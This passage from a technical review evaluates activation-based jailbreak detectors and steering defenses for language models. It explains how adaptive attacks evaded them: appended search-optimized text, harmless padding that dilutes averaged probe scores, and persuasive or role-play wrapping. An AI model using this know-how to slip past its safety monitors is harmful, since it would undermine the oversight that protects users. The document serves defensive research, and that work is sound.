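Derya and Sunar conclude that a successful attack on JBShield has to suppress refusal and evade the detector together. However, the combined attack and the attack on the trigger alone succeeded on the same number of requests, 47. The combined attack has a higher published rate, 53.4% against 50.0%, because its search returned 88 candidates rather than 94. In four other runs of the combined attack, with different layers or a different set of requests, the published rate was between 40.6% and 48.4%.

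All of these rates are many times higher than the 6.1% for inputs that only weakened refusal. Lowering the toxic score is what got inputs past the detector, and there is only weak evidence that deliberately weakening refusal helped further.

#### Why steering still stopped some of them

So far, an attack has counted as a success if it got past JBShield's detector and drew a harmful answer from the model with steering off. When Derya and Sunar turned on JBShield's steering, the combined attack's success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%, or from 47 requests to 27. The drop is surprising at first, because the detector had flagged none of the 47, and a defense that steers only flagged prompts should have left those answers unchanged.

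The two papers differ on when the defense steers. Zhang and colleagues say it steers only after finding both concepts in the prompt. In Derya and Sunar's description, the defense adds the toxic concept when the toxic score is high and, separately, subtracts the jailbreak concept when the jailbreak score is high. Every attacked input kept a high jailbreak score, so under this description the defense would still have subtracted the jailbreak concept. The drop to 30.7% makes sense only if the defense Derya and Sunar tested worked this way.

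The jailbreak half can be quite effective by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the toxic half of the steering on Llama-3-8B, average attack success over nine ready-made jailbreaks was only about 6%, compared with 49% for the undefended model. The jailbreak half did much worse against inputs tuned to defeat JBShield, but it still stopped 20 of the 47.

This limits the damage that coupling can do. A low toxic score kept the detector from firing whatever the jailbreak score was, but the steering had a second switch, on a different signal, that stayed on. Changes to the input that lowered one concept score often raised the other, and in most of the runs that targeted the concept scores, nearly every input kept exactly one score above its threshold. Separate switches would therefore be a better design than a single rule that requires both signals, although 30.7% is still a high failure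 rate. Derya and Sunar did not run the steering against the inputs that only lowered the toxic score, so we can't say whether weakening refusal as well made inputs harder to steer.

#### An earlier adaptive test found nothing

Zhang and colleagues had run adaptive attacks of their own on JBShield. They tried three attack methods on five models, with 50 prompts for each model, and on Llama-3-8B all three had a success rate of 0%. The highest rates on any model were 18% on Vicuna-7B and 14% on Mistral-7B. (The text puts the average for one of the three methods at 0.4%, but the results listed for the five models average 3.6%.)

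The first attack had a 0% success rate on the same model where a later attack reached 53.4%, so the 0% reflects the attack more than the defense. Derya and Sunar could not repeat the earlier test because Zhang and colleagues neither describe the attack in detail nor provide code for it. A low success rate for an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's strength, and the tightness of that bound depends on how hard the attackers tried.

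#### Recalibrating did not repair it

Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 labeled examples of each kind of prompt and ran the combined attack again on each version, to test whether a larger or different calibration set would close the gap.

| Examples of each kind | Success against detection | Success against steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.0% | 32.9% |
| 20 | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| 30 | 53.4% | 30.7% |
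| 40 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| 50 | 53.9% | 32.5% |

The results show no trend with the number of examples. The defense did best with 20 examples and worst with 40. With about 90 inputs in each test, the margin of error is around ±10 percentage points, so much of the variation could be chance. In every version, the toxic score was below its threshold for all the attacked inputs and the jailbreak score was above it.

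The experiment reran the attack against each new version, so it shows that an attacker who knows the new settings can adapt to them. It doesn't show whether inputs made for one version would still work on another, which matters more for a defender who recalibrates often and keeps the settings secret.

Recalibrating with more examples was unlikely to fix the underlying fault, because it changes the vectors and thresholds but keeps the rule. The detector still reads one layer for each concept and still fails to trigger if either score is low. Derya and Sunar ran all of these experiments on one model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others, but any detector with the same rule has the same weakness. They then replaced JBShield's trigger with one that reads several layers and token positions at once.

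## Setting the threshold, and how evasion moves the scores

A trigger can rank prompts well and still fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. Recalibrating JBShield moved its thresholds but did not make it harder to attack. Changing the threshold did help Bosco and Srinivasan, who used a linear probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B. Under one attack, the trigger never fired at the probe's default threshold, but it fired on every prompt when they chose the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts.

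### Ways to choose a threshold

CAST's search maximizes F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) and precision (the share of triggering prompts that are harmful). In counts,

F1 = 2·hits / (2·hits + false alarms + misses)

so a false alarm and a missed harmful prompt lower F1 equally. Lee and colleagues ran the search on 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. For conditions on a single topic, such as hate speech, they had 700 prompts on the topic and 3,500 on other topics, and repeated the 700 five times to balance the set.

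Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, and the rate varied from model to model. On Zephyr, refusals of everyday tasks rose by 6.6 percentage points under CAST, so the trigger must have fired on at least 6.6% of them. On Qwen 1.5 32B, refusals rose by only 0.2 points.

Thresholds can also tie on F1 if the trigger separates the training prompts completely. Suppose every harmful prompt scores above 8 and every harmless one below −20. Any threshold between −20 and 8 then gives an F1 of 1. Lee and colleagues' code replaces its best setting only when a new one has a strictly higher F1, so it keeps whichever tied threshold it tried first. A harmful prompt scoring just above 8 could evade a threshold of 7.9 with a small drop in its score, but would need a drop of about 28 to evade a threshold of −19.9.

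A linear probe's default threshold is usually a probability of 0.5. This corresponds to a threshold of 0 on the raw score s, called the logit, because the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Latent Guard uses a similar midpoint, firing when a prompt's activations are at least as similar to the harmful average as to the harmless one.

The midpoint is easy to find, but its error rates can differ greatly between models. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard's published threshold to harmful and harmless requests rewritten with the same kinds of jailbreak wrapping. On Qwen3-32B, Latent Guard missed 80% of the harmful requests and fired on 3% of the harmless ones. On Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% and fired on 79%. The two error rates added up to between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model. Random firing would give 1, so a different threshold would mostly have traded one kind of error for the other.

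A defender can instead fix the false-alarm rate by scoring a set of harmless prompts and placing the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, sets off the trigger. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. The method needs no harmful examples, and the defender knows in advance about how often the trigger will fire on similar harmless prompts.

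Kasliwal and colleagues tuned each defense until it refused a similar share of harmful prompts, then measured how often it refused harmless ones. With the crime condition, CAST's refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 0.6% to 48.6% across their six models.

### Why balanced data misleads

Half of the prompts in CAST's search were harmful, but most people who use a chat model ask for nothing harmful. The share of prompts that are harmful is called the base rate, and both precision and F1 depend on it. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the general formulas. With recall a, false-alarm rate f and base rate φ,

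precision = aφ / (aφ + f(1 − φ))

F1 = 2 / (1/a + 1/precision)

A hypothetical trigger has two candidate thresholds. The loose one catches 98% of harmful prompts and fires on 5% of harmless ones, while the strict one catches 90% and fires on 0.5%.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| F1 when half of the prompts are harmful | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| F1 when 1% of the prompts are harmful | 0.28 | 0.75 |
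| Harmful prompts caught, out of 100 in 10,000 | 98 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts steered, out of 9,900 in 10,000 | 495 | about 50 |
| Precision when 1% of the prompts are harmful | 17% | 65% |

A search on balanced data picks the loose threshold. When 1% of prompts are harmful, the loose threshold catches eight more harmful prompts than the strict one out of every 10,000 prompts, but it also steers about 445 more harmless ones, and the strict threshold has a much higher F1 score.

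CAST's measured results on Zephyr show the same problem. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, CAST would refuse about 52 more harmful prompts than the model would with no defense, and about 650 more harmless ones.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that the F1-maximizing threshold is half of the best achievable F1 if the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the prompts scored 0.3 are harmful. A best F1 of 0.96 therefore puts the threshold at 0.48. But the scores are calibrated only for the mix of prompts in the data. On balanced data, a prompt that scores 0.48 has odds of 0.48 to 0.52 of being harmful. If harmless prompts instead outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the trigger fires on prompts that have less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

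Lipton and colleagues also showed that if the scores carry no information, flagging everything maximizes F1. On balanced data this gives a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. A search like CAST's would therefore turn a useless condition vector into always-on steering. This may have happened on Llama-3.2-1B, where Kasliwal and colleagues' crime condition gave the same refusal rates as always-on steering, although tuning toward a target refusal rate could have had the same effect.

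Computing F1 at the true base rate would not fully solve the problem, because F1 would still count a missed request for a weapon and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. A defender may well accept many unnecessary refusals to stop one such request. The base rate also has no effect on an attacker, whose prompts are all harmful. It only determines how many other people the trigger inconveniences for each attack it stops.

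#### Accurate monitors with many false alarms

When malicious queries are rare, even a detector with 90% accuracy can raise more false alarms than true ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harmful behavior, gives an example where 8 of 100 queries are malicious. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of each kind flags about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones.

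The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that flags AI agents an attacker has taken over and has an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised about 8 false alerts for each real one when the harmless cases were ordinary (11.7% precision) and about 25 when they were chosen to be difficult (3.9% precision).

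Fixing the false-alarm rate makes explicit how many false alarms the defender accepts, and it often shows how much detection they have to give up. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) required monitors of AI agents to catch 80% of target cases, with false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. The monitors combined activations with other signals and had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two test suites. At thresholds chosen to stay within the 5% budget, they caught 64% and 72%. Even with the 10% budget, they caught only 74% and 78%. A less cautious threshold on the second suite caught 81%, but its false-alarm rate was 11.4%, above the 10% budget.

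A defender also needs enough harmless prompts to estimate such low false-positive rates. If a trigger fires on none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate and a base rate of 1%, precision would be at most about 21%, even though the measured precision was 100%. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety detector, computes precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% from the pessimistic ends of the intervals.

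### An attack aimed at the trigger score

Bosco and Srinivasan's probe on Falcon-Mamba computes a logit for each token and averages the logits over the prompt. Harmful prompts had a median score of 7.8, and harmless ones clustered around −23.7. The default threshold of 0 lies in the wide gap between them, much closer to the harmful scores.

Bosco and Srinivasan designed their adaptive attack, described earlier, only to lower this average. They ran a short, gradient-free automated search for one piece of text that would lower the score when appended to harmful prompts. They fitted the text on one group of prompts and tested it on another.

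The appended text lowered the median score from 7.8 to −7.7, so the trigger never fired at the default threshold and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. Setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate moved it to near −18, and the trigger then fired on all of the same attacked prompts.

The logits show why, but the probabilities that probes usually report would have hidden it.

| | Logit | Probability of harm |
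|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, median | 7.8 | 0.9996 |
| Default threshold | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attacked harmful prompts, median | −7.7 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | about −18 | 1 in 66 million |
| Harmless prompts | about −23.7 | 1 in 19 billion |

The last three probabilities all round to 0.000, so the attacked prompts look harmless even though their scores are only about halfway from those of the harmful prompts to those of the harmless ones. The role-play wrapper that kept RWKV-6's trigger from firing also gave average scores close to 0. Without the logits and a threshold chosen from harmless prompts, we can't tell whether a lower threshold would have caught the wrapped prompts.

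The test used a weak search on a single model. A longer search, or one that used gradients, might have pushed the scores lower. The test also only added text after the harmful request. A person could rewrite the request itself, and Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that their test does not cover this. Failing to find an evasion at −18 is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one at 0.

### Why an average is easy to dilute

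An average gives every token the same weight, so text that has nothing to do with the request counts as much as the request. If a harmful request has n tokens that score a on average, and someone adds m tokens that score b, the trigger score becomes

(n·a + m·b) / (n + m)

For example, if 20 harmful tokens each score 8, their average is 8. Adding 60 tokens that each score −4 lowers the average to −1, below the default threshold, even though the harmful tokens' scores are unchanged.

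Bosco and Srinivasan saw this happen when they added ordinary harmless sentences to prompts, without any search. With two sentences added, the trigger still worked and attack success was 2.5%. With four, it fired on 81% of the prompts and attack success was 19.0%. With eight, it fired on 6% and attack success was 90.0%. Nearly every prompt the trigger missed must have led to a harmful answer, so the model could still follow the request despite the padding.

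Choosing the threshold from harmless prompts solved this problem too. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the averaging trigger fired on every prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences. As text is added, the average approaches the average score of the added text, so here it leveled off near 0, far above −18. The harmless sentences probably score higher than harmless prompts, which score −23.7, because the model reads them after the harmful request and their activations still carry some trace of it. Text written to score very low could pull the average further down, and the appended text in the attack did so.

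#### Giving more weight to harmful tokens

Bosco and Srinivasan's remedy is to weight each token by its own score:

s_pool = Σ w_t · s_t, with w_t = e^(τ·s_t) / Σ e^(τ·s_u)

Here s_t is the score of token t, the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. With τ = 0, the weights are equal and the result is the plain average. As τ grows, the result approaches the highest token score.

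Suppose a request has two tokens that score 8, and an attacker adds four that score −8.

| Way of combining the six scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.7 |
| Harm-weighted, τ = 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Harm-weighted, τ = 1 | 8.0 |

At τ = 1, each added token has about a ten-millionth of the weight of a harmful one, so adding hundreds more would make almost no difference.

Weighting alone works only if the added text can't lower the scores of the harmful tokens. This condition holds when the text comes after the request in a left-to-right model, because each token's activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. Text placed earlier in the prompt, or a reworded request, can still change those scores.

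The harm-weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, above the threshold of 6 set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The text from the search also left the score essentially unchanged, at a median of about 46, and the trigger fired on every prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan then ran a new search aimed directly at the harm-weighted score, but it did not lower the score, and the trigger again fired on every prompt.

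Taking the highest token score worked equally well against the appended text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already introduced the same kind of weighted average as Bosco and Srinivasan's, under the name "softmax probe", and compared it with several alternatives. One alternative averages the scores within a short moving window and takes the highest average. This keeps padding from diluting a harmful passage and stops a single odd token from setting off the trigger.

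That last property matters for long harmless prompts, because a plain average becomes steadier as a prompt gets longer, while the highest score can never fall. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a 10-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 5,000-token document about 39% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, and a harm-weighted average with a small τ is less sensitive than a maximum. Still, a defender should choose the threshold using harmless prompts as long as those users send. Bosco and Srinivasan report that harm weighting left over-refusal unchanged, but they tested over-refusal on short questions.

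### A safety margin

A firing rate of 100% under attack doesn't tell a defender how close the attack came to succeeding. A more informative number is the safety margin, the gap between the lowest score that evasion reached and the threshold:

safety margin = lowest score reached − threshold

For a trigger that fires on low scores, like CAST's on Hermes 2 Pro, the margin is the threshold minus the highest score that any evasion prompt reaches. Only prompts that would still get a useful harmful answer without steering should count. A negative margin means that at least one evasion succeeded.

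Bosco and Srinivasan published medians, so we can calculate the margin for a typical attacked prompt but not for the lowest-scoring one. The last column shows the share of the original distance between the harmful prompts and the threshold that the attack removed.

| Trigger on Falcon-Mamba | Median before attack | Median after attack | Threshold | Gap left | Distance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
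| Plain average, default threshold | 7.8 | −7.7 | 0 | −7.7 | 199% |
| Plain average, 1% false alarms | 7.8 | −7.7 | about −18 | about 10 | about 60% |
| Harm-weighted, 1% false alarms | about 46 | about 46 | 6 | about 40 | under 1% |

The true margin in the second row is between 0 and 10. It is positive because the trigger fired on every attacked prompt, and it is at most 10 because the lowest score can't be above the median. The gaps in the last two rows are on different scales, so the percentages are the better comparison. With the plain average, an attack that moved the scores about 1.7 times as far would get a typical prompt past the threshold, while the harm-weighted score barely moved.

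Further testing can only shrink a measured margin, because another prompt or a longer search may find a lower score but can't raise the lowest one already found. The measured margin is therefore an upper limit on the real one, and it is of little use without a description of how thoroughly the testers searched.

A defender can widen the margin by lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or by changing how the trigger combines token scores so that an attack moves the result less. Harm weighting takes the second approach and reduced the effect of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, so the evidence so far favors it.

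### What a low threshold costs

The 1% in Bosco and Srinivasan's test applies to the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold. At the default threshold of 0, their probe already fired on 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard. Lowering the threshold to −18 adds any prompts that score between −18 and 0, so the rate on OR-Bench-hard must be at least 21% and is probably a good deal higher.

If 5% of harmless traffic resembles OR-Bench-hard, 10,000 harmless prompts would include 500 difficult ones, which would produce at least 105 false alarms. The other 9,500 would produce 95 at a rate of 1%. More than half of the false alarms would therefore affect the few people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, and almost all of those alarms would lead to a refusal, as in the earlier OR-Bench-hard test.

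Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that false positives could be even more common. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many plain harmless prompts as the model itself refused (about 1%), then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts they had reworded to look suspicious. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class flagged 35% of the reworded prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30% to 40%, depending on its training data. The models themselves refused only 4.5%.

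At that low threshold, the probe also did well against attacks. Among harmful prompts that the models answered, it flagged 72% of those with persuasive framing and 79% of those with jailbreak wrapping. But much of this success came from firing on anything with unusual framing, which a defender who looked only at these figures and the 1% would miss. The same threshold can therefore look robust to evasion and still flag too many harmless prompts to be usable.

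#### Matching the model's own false-alarm rate

To compare monitors fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold separately for each model, so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. They then compared the shares of harmful prompts caught. The test had 1,712 reworded harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 300 had jailbreak-style wrapping and 236 were everyday requests with one or two words that sound violent or criminal, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The figures below are medians over 15 models.

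| What decides | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the instruction | 22.5% |
| Linear probe at the end of the instruction | 31.5% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings, without activations | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard at the last token before the reply | 43.9% |

At the end of the instruction, the activation monitors were no better than the model's own refusals, and Latent Guard was clearly worse. Latent Guard caught more only at the last token before the reply.

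Mishra and colleagues argue that at this token it mostly measures what the model is about to do. They tested this by taking pairs of models, A and B, and looking only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they calculated the AUC with which its monitor's score predicted its own refusals, and combined the two:

Π = AUC of A + AUC of B − 1

If both scores measured only the harm in the request, they would rank these prompts the same way. Any success one score had in predicting its model's refusals would then be matched by the other's failure, and Π would be 0. On the reworded prompts, Π was about 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Among 38 monitors that read activations in different ways, every one with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the model's refusals by 4 to 10 percentage points. None with a Π of 0.18 or less beat them by more than 3 points,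 and no monitor had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

This is a serious problem for a conditional defense, because its trigger is most useful on the harmful prompts that the model would answer. At the matched threshold, Latent Guard at the last token fired on 94% of the harmful prompts that the models refused but only 18% of those they answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. They had a language model read 135 such replies to harmful prompts, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in other words. Catching some of that 18% was therefore less useful than it looks, and many of the prompts that the monitor missed would not count as evasions.

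Persuasive framing was the clearest weakness. On each of the three models where the researchers counted, between 366 and 568 of 750 harmful requests wrapped in a legitimate-sounding argument got an answer and were missed by both versions of Latent Guard and by Llama Guard 3.

The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold changed the ranking of the monitors. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold only on harmless requests with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction beat the model's refusals by 47 percentage points. But at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models refused only 4% of them. When the threshold was set only on those wrapped prompts, the probe did 8 points worse than the refusals.

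The matched thresholds are also imprecise, since each one depends on about 24 harmless prompts per model. Every monitor in the study read a single token position instead of combining scores across the whole prompt, so we can't tell from the results whether a harm-weighted average would catch more of these rewordings at the same false-alarm rate.

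## Triggers that read several layers, positions or moments

Harm-weighted pooling makes a trigger score harder to dilute, but the trigger is still one-sided. It fires when the score passes the threshold on the harmful side, so an input can evade it by moving the score far enough in the other direction. A two-sided trigger fires on any input unlike the prompts the defender has already seen, whichever way it differs.

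Suppose harmless prompts score between −1 and 1 and plain harmful ones between 9 and 11. A one-sided trigger with a threshold of 5 does not fire at 4, 0 or −20. A two-sided trigger that treats both groups as normal fires anywhere outside the two bands, including at 4 and −20, but not at 10. This design relies on the model already refusing plain harmful requests, so the trigger only has to find the disguised ones.

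### Fifteen readings and one distance

After defeating JBShield on Llama-3-8B, Derya and Sunar built Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a two-sided trigger for the same model. RTV takes the activations of a prompt's last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 and computes each one's cosine similarity with that layer's refusal direction, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. They calibrated it on 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, without any jailbreak examples, and recorded each group's average list and how the numbers varied.

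RTV then measures how far a new prompt lies from each group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

x is the prompt's list of numbers, μ is the average of the group's lists, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix. If each list has only one number, d is how many standard deviations the prompt lies from the average.

With several readings, the distance also depends on how they vary together. Suppose the readings at two layers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A prompt with readings (1, 1) lies at a distance of 1.03. A prompt with readings (1, −1) lies at 4.47, although each of its readings is just as ordinary on its own.

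RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and fires if it exceeds a threshold. Derya and Sunar set the threshold at about 4.7, so that 5% of the calibration prompts would trigger RTV. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful test prompts, and 7.1 for inputs that had evaded JBShield's detector.

At that threshold, RTV caught all 164 evading inputs in the test. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 133 (81.1%). The second figure is unreliable because 1% of the 200 ordinary test prompts is only two prompts. It is also unclear how the 164 inputs were chosen, since the attack runs on JBShield had returned 463 candidates in total.

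The 5% counts harmless and plain harmful prompts together, so it is not quite a false-alarm rate. In testing, RTV fired on 7 of 100 harmless prompts and 3 of 100 plain harmful ones. The harmless prompts were everyday Alpaca instructions, so the rate on sensitive but legitimate questions could be higher.

The low trigger rate on plain harmful prompts is deliberate, so the defense depends on the model to refuse them itself. Llama-3-8B has had a lot of safety training, but Hermes 2 Pro refused only 19.3% of plain harmful requests without steering, and a trigger like RTV would leave nearly all the rest unsteered. A defender of such a model could measure distance only from the harmless group, so that plain harmful prompts also set off the trigger.

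#### Results on ready-made jailbreaks

Derya and Sunar also ran RTV on nine published jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts for each, and compared it with JBShield's detector.

| Jailbreak | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten by another language model (PAIR) | 58% | 77% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 88% | 98% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected from the internet | 96% | 91% |
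| Each of the other five methods | 100% | 97–100% |

The comparison favors JBShield because it calibrates on 30 examples of each jailbreak family, which requires knowing the kind of attack in advance. Even so, 58% on PAIR is poor. PAIR's rewrites are fluent text with readings close to those of harmless prompts, so a trigger that looks for unusual activations has little to detect.

Two of the perfect scores were for requests translated into Zulu and requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Both look very different from the English prompts used for calibration, and RTV may have fired for that reason alone. If so, it would also fire on a harmless question in Zulu, which Derya and Sunar did not test.

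#### How much the extra layers add

RTV caught most of the evading inputs even when it read only one layer. With five tokens at layer 18 alone, it caught 97.6%. It caught 95.1% with layer 32 alone, 68.9% with layer 25 alone, and 99.4% with layers 18 and 32 together. With all three layers but only the last token, it caught 92.7%.

These inputs had evaded JBShield, but nobody had adapted them to RTV. Extra layers might matter far more against an attacker who knows about them, but the adaptive tests covered only the full version, so we can't tell.

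### Whether conflicting demands protect the trigger

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its directions, calibration data and threshold. They tried two adaptive attacks on 100 requests each. The more successful one got an undetected harmful answer to 7.0% of the requests, compared with 53.4% for their attack on JBShield's detector, and took 13 times as many search steps on average.

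Most attempts used nearly all of the search's fixed limit, so a longer search might do better, though it would take more computation. The successful attempts ended much earlier than average. Derya and Sunar infer from this that a few requests are naturally easy to disguise and the rest are not, but seven successes are weak evidence for that. Optimized inputs have defeated other activation monitors, so 7% is better treated as a lower bound on RTV's failure rate.

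The attack overcame the model's refusal for 95% of the inputs, but nearly all of them still set off the trigger. Against JBShield, evading the detector had been easier than overcoming refusal.

Derya and Sunar explain this by a conflict along the refusal direction. An attacker has to move the activation one way to stop the model refusing and the opposite way to make the prompt look harmless.

A conflict like this would help a defender. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the score is the refusal reading and the model answers a harmful request only if its reading falls below −2. A reading of −3 then gets an answer without firing a one-sided trigger, but it fires a two-sided trigger because it lies outside the harmless band. No reading inside the band gets an answer. The earlier toy case needed opposing trigger and refusal directions for real protection, whereas a two-sided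 trigger can provide it with a single direction. This protection disappears if the model already complies at a reading of 4, because the attacker can then aim for 0.

The readings that Derya and Sunar report do not establish that RTV benefits from such a conflict. They define the refusal direction r as the harmful average minus the harmless average, which implies

r·(harmful average) − r·(harmless average) = |r|² > 0

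so harmful prompts should have the higher readings. Yet they report mostly positive readings for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. The likeliest explanation is that the experiments used the direction with its sign reversed. The two groups still lie at opposite ends, and weakening refusal moves a harmful prompt toward the harmless end, which is also the way it has to move to look harmless. At a single layer the two demands therefore agree, at least until the prompt overshoots the harmless range.

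The measurements do support a different explanation. At layer 18, the inputs that had evaded JBShield lay between the harmful and harmless groups, but by layer 32 the model's own processing had moved them back toward the harmful group. An attacker would have to make all 15 values fit together, and a change at layer 18 does not control everything the layers in between do to the activation. That is a good reason to read several layers, but it depends on the model. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B, and the layers would have to be chosen separately for other models.

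### Reading the activations during the answer

A trigger that reads the answer as well as the prompt can catch a harmful request it missed in the prompt, with little extra computation. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only activations the model has already computed for each new token, so it needs no second pass through the model.

*ForeSight* (2026) trains a predictor on activations from several layers, read as soon as the model generates its first token. The training labels come from the complete answer, so the predictor learns to predict whether the answer will be harmful, regardless of how the prompt looks. This addresses the RWKV-6 case, in which a role-play wrapper kept the trigger from firing but the model gave few harmful answers.

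Reading past the first token is useful because an answer can open with a refusal and then turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, found this pattern in nine of the ten answers to one group of requests. The disclaimers that Falcon-Mamba-7B wrote before complying are the same problem.

Reading for longer creates a new source of false alarms. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a detector that estimates a risk q for each token and combines the estimates into a running total:

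R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_t)

The total risk R can never fall. If every token of a harmless answer had a risk of 0.1%, R would be about 10% after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000, above the 50% threshold. On one of the two benchmarks, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of the answers.

The detector can also flag an answer after the user has read part of it. On one model, it caught 87.0% of harmful answers, and the median first alarm came 17.0% of the way through the answer.

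#### Steering token by token

TRACE also steers activations, regardless of the running total. Garg and colleagues sorted the activations from thousands of answers into 800 recurring patterns and scored each pattern by how often it appeared in harmful answers. As the model writes, TRACE matches each token's activation to the nearest pattern. If that pattern is associated with harm, TRACE rotates the activation toward the average of a nearby harmless pattern, by a larger angle for a more harmful pattern. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged.

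The evaluation compared TRACE with CAST and with always-on refusal steering on prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark. Attack success covers the prompts that the unsteered model answered harmfully, and the refusal figures cover those it answered safely.

| Model | Method | Attack success | Refusals, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Always-on | 0.0% | 24.9% → 96.5% |
| | CAST | 27.8% | 24.9% → 49.0% |
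| | TRACE | 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always-on | 0.0% | 31.0% → 92.7% |
| | CAST | 70.9% | 30.5% → 42.7% |
| | TRACE | 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |
| InternLM3-8B | Always-on | 0.0% | 23.3% → 99.9% |
| | CAST | 29.7% | 23.5% → 46.6% |
| | TRACE | 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% |

CAST and TRACE let through broadly similar numbers of attacks, but CAST caused many more new refusals. On a second benchmark, S-Eval, TRACE had lower attack success on all three models. Some of CAST's extra refusals may have been appropriate, because a safe answer can follow a harmful prompt. The unsteered models refused 50% to 85% of the S-Eval prompts in this group, which suggests that many of them were harmful. A trigger that reads the prompt would fire on those even when the answer was safe, but a trigger that reads the answer would not.

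TRACE's remaining failures mostly occurred even though the trigger fired, because the steering was too weak or came at the wrong tokens. On Qwen3-8B, TRACE edited at least one token in 283 of the 284 harmful answers, and about 63% of their tokens on average, yet 30.6% of the attacks still succeeded. Garg and colleagues warn that part of the drop in attack success may come from degraded text, and they tested no attack designed with knowledge of TRACE.

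Stopping the answer instead of steering it, as in Mitra's defense, would avoid these steering failures, though Mitra's own results no longer have support.

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both published accounts of activation probes built for their commercial models. Neither account describes steering the model when the probe fires, so they are relevant only to the trigger half of a conditional defense.

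Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes that Google then deployed. They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted error. Compared with a missed attack, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than half as much.

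Very long prompts caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, where the harmful request was a tiny part of a large body of code. The table shows results for three of their probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked directly to classify the prompt. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories.

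| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The plain average missed almost every long attack, a far larger dilution effect than in Bosco and Srinivasan's test. Taking the highest-scoring tokens fixed this but raised false alarms. Two other versions of this probe fired on 44% and 82% of the long ordinary prompts. Of the three, the ten-token window best balanced missed attacks against false alarms.

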